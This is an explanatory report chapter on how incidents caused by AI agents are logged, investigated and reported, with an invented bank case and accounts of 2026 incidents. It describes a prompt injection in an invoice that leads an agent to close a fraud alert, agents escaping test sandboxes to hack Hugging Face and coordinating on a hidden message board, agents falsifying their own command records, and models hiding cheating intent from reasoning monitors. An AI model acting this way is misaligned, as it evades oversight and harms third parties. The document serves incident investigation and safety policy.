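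A short report can also make different failures look alike. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database might list both as collisions with injuries, which would not help an engineer prevent either.

### An invented incident: the agent closes a case

In this invented incident, a bank's case-management system closes alert 5120 at 14:02 one Tuesday. The alert concerns money moving rapidly through a customer's account. The closure comes from the alert-triage agent's user account, although the agent's certificate only lets it recommend an outcome. By evening the money has left the bank.

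The agent may not have closed the case. Since a software change the previous Thursday, it has shared its account with the bank's approval service, which closes a case after an analyst approves the agent's recommendation. Investigators therefore have four explanations to consider.

| Explanation | Record to examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A document contained a hostile instruction | A copy of everything the agent read before the closure | The agent closes the case just as often when testers remove the instruction |
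| The agent's permissions were too wide | The account's access rights at 14:02, and the history of changes to them | The account had no right to close cases |
| The model made an error | The model's exact output, and the command the harness sent | The model only recommended closure, and the harness turned this into a command |
| An analyst approved carelessly | The approval service's own log, with the analyst, case, action and time | No analyst had approved anything by 14:02 |

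The investigators compared the logs. At 14:01:50 the agent read an invoice with small print saying that compliance had finished its review and the case should be marked as closed. At 14:02:07 the model wrote a command to close the case, and the harness passed it on unchanged. The case-management system closed the case a second later. An analyst approved the agent's recommendation without opening the evidence, but only at 14:05, so the approval could not have caused the closure.

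The access history shows why the command worked. The approval service needs the right to close cases, so an administrator gave that right to the shared account on Thursday, and the agent gained it too.

The invoice probably prompted the command, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The investigators therefore repeat the case in a test environment, with the same model version, settings and records. The agent tries to close the case in 38 of 50 runs with the instruction in the invoice, and in none of 50 without it. By the 3/n rule, the agent could try to close such a case up to about 6% of the time without the instruction, but the instruction clearly makes a large difference.

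Two of the four explanations are therefore correct, and a third is partly correct, since the model should not have treated text in an invoice as an instruction. The bank needs to give the agent its own account without the right to close cases. It should also report the model's weakness to the vendor, because other customers' agents may have wider permissions.

If the harness had saved only a link to the invoice and the fraudster had since replaced the file, the investigators could easily have mistaken the closure for an unprompted model error. Trout and colleagues warn that hostile text on an outside web page may change or disappear, so the harness should save the content the agent received.

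If the approval service had lost its log for that hour, the investigators could not have ruled out an earlier approval. Zhao would treat the lost log as a separate failing and would not count the missing approval as a violation.

The source of an approval record also matters. In a hypothetical teaching case by Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms the action in the agent's own chat window. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no matching permission. The confirmation shows only that somebody using that account clicked a button, so the email broke the firm's policy. The policy requires each permission to name the recipient and identify the attachment, so that nobody can use approval of one email to send another. A draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, but they do not include details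 such as the recipient.

### What evaluators find when they read logs

Most benchmarks report only whether an agent passed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show that this can be misleading in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They read logs from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policy.

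Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy; eight had ambiguous instructions; and eight had database or grading errors. The score is the share of tasks at which an agent succeeds five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents reliably passed fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks. However, the search for flaws started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the AI judges had instructions to skip runs that had passed. The search was therefore much better at finding good work that the benchmark had marked wrong than bad work it had marked right.

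The logs also showed differences in behaviour between agents with similar scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The two had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, so a certifier who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either. Both models are old, but the same thing could happen with new ones.

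Kirgis and colleagues collected similar findings from other evaluators. Some agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, and others copied a bug fix from a later version of the code. Scores can also be too low. One team raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

Reading logs takes a lot of time, so evaluators use AI models to search them. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had identified by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The models therefore missed few flawed tasks but raised many false alarms. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and a manual review by Amazon researchers matched that of Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks. An auditor can reasonably use a model to find suspicious runs, but a person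 should read those runs before anyone withdraws a certificate.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will look there first for an explanation. This reasoning can be very informative. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent wrote down its plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks on its code.

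However, the text may leave out what drove the action. For example, an agent that closed a case because of an invoice might write only that the payments looked normal. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that models' explanations do not always match how they reached their answers. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions.

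Investigators should therefore use an agent's written reasoning to suggest explanations, then test them by repeating the task with one thing changed. These tests require the original model version, which the vendor may have retired. Vendors would have to keep old versions available and give investigators secure access to them, which is expensive and exposes trade secrets. A bank could reserve such tests for serious incidents and rely on its records of inputs and actions for other incidents.

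### Altered and missing entries

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. A common protection is a hash chain, which gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions from a separate machine, calculates the fingerprint of entry number i as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the content of the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 32-byte code. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

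A person who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after making a change. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators store the latest fingerprint somewhere that nobody can overwrite. Others would put it on a blockchain, though *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) accepts that a trusted timestamping service may provide similar protection. For a bank, it would be simpler to send the fingerprint to the certifier. The bank should do this often, because entries logged since the last transfer remain easy to rewrite. If it sends the fingerprint only at midnight, someone could change the 14:02 entry that afternoon without being detected.

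None of this helps if the harness never recorded the action. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log outside the harness caught all 28. Zhao proves that a better chain cannot solve the problem, because the log of an agent that takes a forbidden action and leaves it out can be identical to the log of an agent that never took the action, and the two cannot be distinguished from that log alone.

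The remedy is a second log from a system that the agent and its operators cannot alter, such as the case-management system. Auditors check each log against the other. A closure that appears only in the case-management log is an omission from the agent's log, while one that appears only in the agent's log may be a false entry or a failed command. The bank has to send every consequential action through a system that keeps such a log, and somebody has to investigate the mismatches. Zhao's proofs also assume that the second log is accurate and independent, which is doubtful if the teams behind the two logs report to the same manager. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real logs.

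### Shared accounts

In the invented incident, investigators needed several logs to find out whether the agent or the approval service had used the account. Zhao gives an example in which the logs cannot show who used the account. A mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, or a person may have used the same account.

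Each agent should therefore have its own credential, and each task should have an identifier that every system copies into its log. On a platform with thousands of agents, staff would have to issue, renew and cancel thousands of credentials. Older banking systems may have nowhere to store a task identifier, and changing them could cost more than the agent did. A bank can start with the systems that move money, close cases or contact customers.

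### Private data and how long to keep it

A complete log of the alert-triage agent's work would contain customers' names, their payments and the bank's suspicions about them, so a thief might learn as much from the log as from the case files.

Removing personal details protects customers but can destroy evidence. Software that deletes free text from invoices, for example, would also have deleted the instruction to close alert 5120. *aiAuthZ* proposes that the bank erase the sensitive content after a set period but keep the fingerprints and the record of each decision. The hash chain still works, and investigators can confirm what the agent did and when. They can no longer read the invoice unless somebody else has kept a copy, which they can check against the fingerprint to see whether it is genuine.

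Restricting access to a few approved investigators keeps more of the evidence intact, but fewer people can then spot mistakes in the investigation, and the public has to take the findings on trust. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators publish part of the data or report regularly on trends.

Companies that supply models may delete their records quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A bank with such an agreement must keep its own copy, or investigators may have no records to examine.

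Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, with a longer default for riskier work and an extension if an investigation needs more time. Each extra month of data increases the harm from a leak, which is a stronger reason to delete logs than the storage they take up. Storage should not be the main obstacle for an agent that mostly handles text. If each alert produced two megabytes of logs, 10,000 alerts a month would fill only 20 gigabytes.

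### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12*, in the wording before the amendments of July 2026, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications and help the provider and the user monitor the system.

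The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants has no such list, so it can largely decide how much detail to log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering either.

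The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records they maintain under financial services law. Article 19 (unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same six-month minimum for providers. The duty to build in logging starts in December 2027 for the AI Act's main list of high-risk uses, along with the Act's other requirements for those uses. According to Zhao, it starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

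Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A bank might control the approval log while its vendor holds the harness log and a model company holds the model's inputs and outputs. If the model company is neither the provider nor the user of the high-risk system, these two articles don't require it to keep any records. Contracts with suppliers therefore have to specify who keeps which records, for how long, and who may demand them after an incident. These terms are especially important for agents that probably aren't high-risk, such as the alert-triage agent.

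## Who investigates when an agent causes harm?

When an AI agent causes harm, the company that ran it usually investigates first, because it holds the records and can switch the agent off. Outsiders usually take part only if the company invites them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers all published accounts of it.

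OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and used them to enter parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

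### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a security evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline, blocked the flaw and restarted security evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

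Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

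The connection therefore depended on the victim and the operator comparing evidence. A smaller company than Hugging Face might not have noticed the intrusion, or might have treated it as an ordinary criminal attack. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has published a check of this claim.

### Two reports with different scopes

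METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and theirs is 91. Their report is longer but covers less of what an accident investigator would want to know.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
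|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | OpenAI | OpenAI invited the researchers, who took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to its models |
| Who did the work | OpenAI staff, with outside lawyers and advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher |
| Time | 37 days from linking the events to publication | Six days on site, and 28 days from agreement to publication |
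| Access | Its own systems, alerts and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Scope | The intrusion, the response and planned repairs | Seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour |
| Main gap | Its review of how it handles such incidents was unfinished | Safeguards, the extent of the breach, training causes and OpenAI's response were out of scope |

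The outside researchers changed the explanation of the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to help them pass their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that most were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake and wanted a way to pass anyway. Checking that every task had a solution might therefore have helped, while hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason to attack.

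Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the researchers found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none did so. OpenAI's report also describes the history of missed signals and the planned repairs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as of security.

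### How access changed the findings

OpenAI and the researchers originally planned two days on site. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. They then sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

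OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only from this set that agents in small experiments had successfully falsified some records of their own commands, so a report written after the first visit would have left that out. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back twice, but it had no obligation to.

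Even then, Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made several errors, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misreported something. A different developer's model would have been more independent, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

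OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR needs good relationships with developers, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their findings.

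A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for legislation if companies would not accept a fully independent investigation. The criticism is fair about the scope, because the public still has no independent answer on whether OpenAI should have stopped its evaluations in June or whether its repairs will work. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

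According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that outside researchers also investigate whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

### When the test is part of the cause

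Four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models show why investigators should examine the people who set up a test as well as the agent. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

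Responsibility is therefore divided among the partner that built the environment, Anthropic, which supplied a model without its usual security safeguards, and the model that carried out the intrusions. Investigators who blamed only the model could leave the faulty environment in place for another agent to enter, while those who blamed only the configuration might never ask whether the model had seen signs that its targets were real.

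Anthropic also took a long time to find all the cases. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. The prospect of an outside investigation therefore improved the internal one before METR had examined anything.

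Independent evaluators can have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour during its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its evaluations and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. An evaluator that helped set up a test should not lead the investigation into what went wrong.

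Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* describes a collision involving an autonomous vessel that was running with reduced safety features. According to the published lessons, companies should staff such tests properly and give the local port authority a written plan, a schedule and a list of precautions beforehand. AI developers could similarly tell a named authority when they plan to test agents without safeguards, so that somebody outside the company knows whom to call if the agent acts outside the test.

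### Late notice to governments

Some incidents have also affected governments. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a Claude model sent the police a false tip about a murder through a website. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which were processed. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than its earlier ones and informed the White House and the agencies concerned.

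The Philadelphia police said in a press release that they were the force that had received the tip. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, so the police need to know quickly that it is false, even if the developer thinks the consequences are small. In Australia, the government was notified months after an incident involving the online portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agency that learns of an incident so late may have deleted its own records of it, and cannot easily tell which of its decisions relied on false information.

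The Insider reports that in October the Trump administration told AI companies to remedy incidents involving their models and notify those affected. Its article mentions no deadline or penalty. Companies can comply only if they know what their agents have done.

### How an accident board works

Transport has a better-established way of investigating accidents. In its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes itself as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent future ones.

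The board doesn't write safety rules. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules were too weak. The board can subpoena documents and testimony. It also lets manufacturers, airlines and unions contribute technical experts to the fact-finding, since they know the equipment best. But only the board analyses the evidence and determines the probable cause. METR had no power to demand evidence from OpenAI, and OpenAI could edit the result.

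The NTSB can't fine anyone or enforce its recommendations. In June 2026 it repeated earlier advice to withdraw a type of railway tank car faster (NTSB, *Press releases*). The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Shares Hard Lessons From Dali, Grande Costa D'Avorio, Titan and More* reports that a yearly collection of 49 marine investigations highlights a dozen problems, such as poor maintenance and fatigue, that recur every year. A good explanation of an accident is therefore not enough to prevent the next one. The board's influence comes from publishing its advice and recording whether the recipients act on it.

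### An uncrewed boat on Lake Erie

One of the NTSB's recent cases involved an autonomous system. On 10 August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie hit a small uncrewed research vessel owned by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government science agency. The motorboat's operator had minor injuries, and the research vessel was a total loss. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the research vessel was in a mode that automatically returned it to its position if it drifted more than 150 feet away, while a remote pilot passively monitored it from shore.

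The pilot of the uncrewed vessel was working from home, and the vessel's navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. The motorboat, whose operator had six decades of experience, was travelling at about 20 knots with its radar and identification receiver off, which was legal for a boat of its size.

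Beyond one person's failure to watch and the other's failure to look, the investigators found that the vessel was too hard to see, that NOAA had misjudged the risk of leaving it among pleasure boats, and that no industry-wide standards covered such vessels. On 27 October 2026 the board issued six recommendations. It asked the manufacturer to make the vessel more visible, NOAA to test whether other boats could detect its vessels, and the Coast Guard to write national standards.

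It also asked NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's location, mode of operation and actual level of autonomy. The same advice would suit a bank whose analysts approve an agent's recommendations without thinking.

### Would this work for software?

The Lake Erie investigation took more than two years. A bank might change the model behind its agent several times in that period, so advice from an equally long investigation could arrive after the system was no longer in use. Software investigators can work faster in some ways because they can rerun a case, but even METR could not query the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A board would need the power to order a company to preserve a model and run it under supervision.

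The number of incidents is a harder problem. Suppose a board had 60 investigators working in teams of three, and each case took a team six weeks. The board could complete about 170 investigations a year. If the alert-triage agent fabricated a fact in one alert out of 1,000, a single bank with 10,000 alerts a month would produce 120 incidents or near misses a year.

A board would therefore have to choose which incidents to investigate. It could take deaths, large losses, attacks on third parties, and failures that might affect many deployments through a shared model or harness. Companies could investigate the rest and report them in a common format. The board should also pick some minor cases at random to investigate, since companies may understate the importance of their own incidents.

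Confidentiality is easier to handle than companies sometimes suggest. The NTSB already sees manufacturers' trade secrets and protects them by law. An AI board could read complete transcripts but delay publishing details of a security flaw until the vendor had fixed it. Importantly, and unlike in METR's arrangement, the board rather than the company under investigation would decide what to remove.

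Aviation also has rules for accidents that involve several countries. Under an international agreement, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may take part. Investigators can also make recommendations to organisations in other countries. After a floatplane crash that killed ten people, the US NTSB made recommendations to Canada's regulator and a Canadian manufacturer. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* records that the agency closed three of them in April 2026, after the manufacturer had dealt with the fault.

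Governments have no such agreement on who investigates when an AI agent causes harm. A model from California might run on a server in Ireland for a German bank and harm a customer in Singapore. All four governments could have a reason to investigate, but Singapore's might have no power over the company that holds the logs. Governments would have to agree in advance on who leads the investigation and who must preserve evidence for the others.

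### Who must report an incident?

A company can hide an agent's mistake more easily than an air crash can be hidden, so an investigation board or a regulator depends on reports. The EU's AI Act and two US state laws set the main AI-specific reporting duties.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The authority in the country where the incident occurred | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
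| EU AI Act, Article 26 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | A developer of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
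| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large developer of frontier models | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

In California, a developer that sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider carries out the investigation itself. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For the Act's main list of high-risk uses, these rules will have little effect until December 2027.

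California's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers tampering with a model, or losing control of one, if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls is covered only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether California's duty applied depends on how one reads the deception category. A serious intrusion into another company could therefore fall outside the definition.

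All these duties also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 15-day limit that starts at discovery would have begun seven months after the incident. A deadline encourages a company to report known incidents quickly, but gives it no direct reason to look for unknown ones. Legislators could require companies to search the logs of high-risk tests at fixed intervals.

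The largest gap concerns organisations that deploy agents they did not build. Neither state law requires a bank to report a loss caused by its agent. In the EU, the alert-triage agent is probably not high-risk, so Articles 26 and 73 would not apply to it. Older rules cover some incidents. US banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their services or is likely to. EU data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a leak of personal data.

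But neither rule fits the earlier example of the invented salary payment, because no system went down and no data leaked. The bank may have to report the suspicious transactions late, but it may not have to mention the agent. The vendor and other banks with the same product might never hear about the failure. A certificate could partly solve this by requiring its holder to report such cases to the certifier, who could warn the others.

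### Near misses

On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, which was a near miss for the outside world. The responders repaired the flaw they had found, but the agents found another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of such warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents at other companies were also improvising message boards, so an outside reader with reports from several developers might have seen the pattern sooner.

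OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how serious each is and who may stop a run. It is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the person on call doesn't respond to an alert. These changes are sensible because on 27 June people saw the alert but had no agreed rule requiring them to stop the run.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) offers two scales for comparing near misses. "Overreach" is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's intentions, and "deceptiveness" covers the steps it took to avoid detection. If two agents each try and fail to close a case, one that deletes the error message would score higher on deceptiveness than one that openly reports the attempt. The agent that deleted the message would deserve more attention, even though the bank lost nothing either time.

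METR has also disclosed near misses of its own, two attacks by outsiders on its systems in 2026. It believes that neither exposed sensitive information, but in one the attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. These disclosures let other organisations check for the same weakness without suffering the attack.

The US space agency, NASA, has run a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and passes the lessons on. The system works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator can, but it generally will not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

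This is harder for a certifier of agents to copy, because even a blocked attempt at a prohibited action can mean that an agent fails a minimum requirement. A bank that reports one could therefore lose its certificate. The easiest solution is for software to send every blocked attempt to the certifier automatically, so that the bank doesn't decide whether to report it. Staff can report in confidence what software can't detect, such as an invented payment that an analyst caught just before approval. A rise in reports should not by itself count against the bank, since it may only mean that analysts are checking more carefully.

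### Learning and blame

People are less likely to explain a mistake if explaining it could get them fired. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the run on 27 June are probably the best source on what they knew and which rules they had. If the company disciplined them for that advice, their colleagues would learn to put less in writing.

Lawyers create a similar problem. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, a common arrangement that can keep some of the experts' work out of court. This protection makes a company more willing to let experts look for embarrassing facts, but it may also keep those facts from the people who could learn from them.

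US law deals with this by barring the NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Litigants can still use the underlying facts in court, and other agencies can still impose penalties. Under a similar rule for agents, a victim could obtain the logs and sue the bank, but could not quote the board's opinion about what the bank should have done.

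A company that conceals evidence about a failure should lose its protection. Cruise lost its permits partly because California's regulator concluded that the company had misrepresented what its car had done after a crash. A company that reports a failure promptly should face a milder penalty, but one that deletes logs or shows investigators only part of the evidence should face a worse penalty than it would have for the original mistake. The people harmed need compensation in either case, and the company still has to pay it if investigators find that many small causes contributed.

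### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a national safety board for algorithms almost a decade ago, and the incidents of 2026 have made the idea more urgent. A LessWrong commenter wants companies to give a neutral body the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, once an incident exceeds a set severity. METR proposes using independent researchers, who could start sooner but would still need each developer's permission.

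One objection to such a board is that independent experts are scarce. The board could borrow specialists from companies, as the NTSB does, but would need enough staff of its own to judge what they say. Another objection is that agents work in industries that already have regulators. Banking supervisors know more about money laundering, and hospital regulators more about medicine, than a general AI board would. That is a good reason for the board to concentrate on causes that cross industries, such as a fault in a widely used model, and leave the rest to the existing regulators.

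Companies may also worry that a board would delay urgent repairs to preserve evidence. OpenAI had to remove compromised accounts and rebuild systems within hours, and no investigator should have stopped it. Evidence rules would have to let a company contain the damage first, as long as it copied the affected systems where possible and recorded each change.

The United States has already tried an accident board for software. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, to study major security failures. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a break-in to government email accounts. The board could not subpoena evidence, so it relied on companies' cooperation, and some of its members worked for technology firms with an interest in the findings. In January 2025 the department dismissed its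 members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Legislation would need to give an AI board subpoena power, a budget and fixed terms, because otherwise the government could dissolve it during an inconvenient investigation.

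## What do human supervisors do when they cannot check every action?

Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 full-time reviewers who never pause. Thirty seconds is enough to see that an agent wants to add a note to a customer's file, but not to open the file and find out whether the note is true. At five minutes per action, the bank would need about 210 reviewers.

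Waiting for approval also slows the agent down. If a case takes 40 actions and each approval takes ten minutes to arrive, the waiting adds nearly seven hours to a job the agent could have finished in minutes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she would gain little from it if she approved every reply and appointment.

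The bank can hire more reviewers, let the existing ones work faster, or decide that most actions don't need approval. If nobody chooses, the reviewers will probably work faster.

### Attention fades when the machine is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and so is least prepared to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

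Later experiments support Bainbridge's concern. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system was consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The problem disappeared when volunteers had no other tasks, but people who approve an agent's actions usually have other work.

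Rare faults are also harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Fewer faults still get through when faults are rare, since the volunteers missed a tool in 3.5% of all images in the first case and 0.3% in the second. But a bank that assumes its reviewers catch nearly every fault will be wrong, and the share they miss will grow as its agent improves and faults become rarer.

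Mitchell and colleagues write that users have to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They add that the agent's plans, tool calls and written reasoning are long and arrive quickly. Developers who supervise coding agents therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

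People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own opinion. A bank could ask its analysts to record a provisional verdict on an alert before they see the agent's. This would take longer, so it makes most sense for a small number of serious cases.

Over several years, the loss of skill may matter more than fatigue. A trainee who has only approved an agent's investigations may never learn to conduct one, and the bank will eventually run out of people who can tell a good investigation from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. These recommendations come from a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation rather than people who have supervised agents for months.

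Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures don't show whether they stepped in soon enough.

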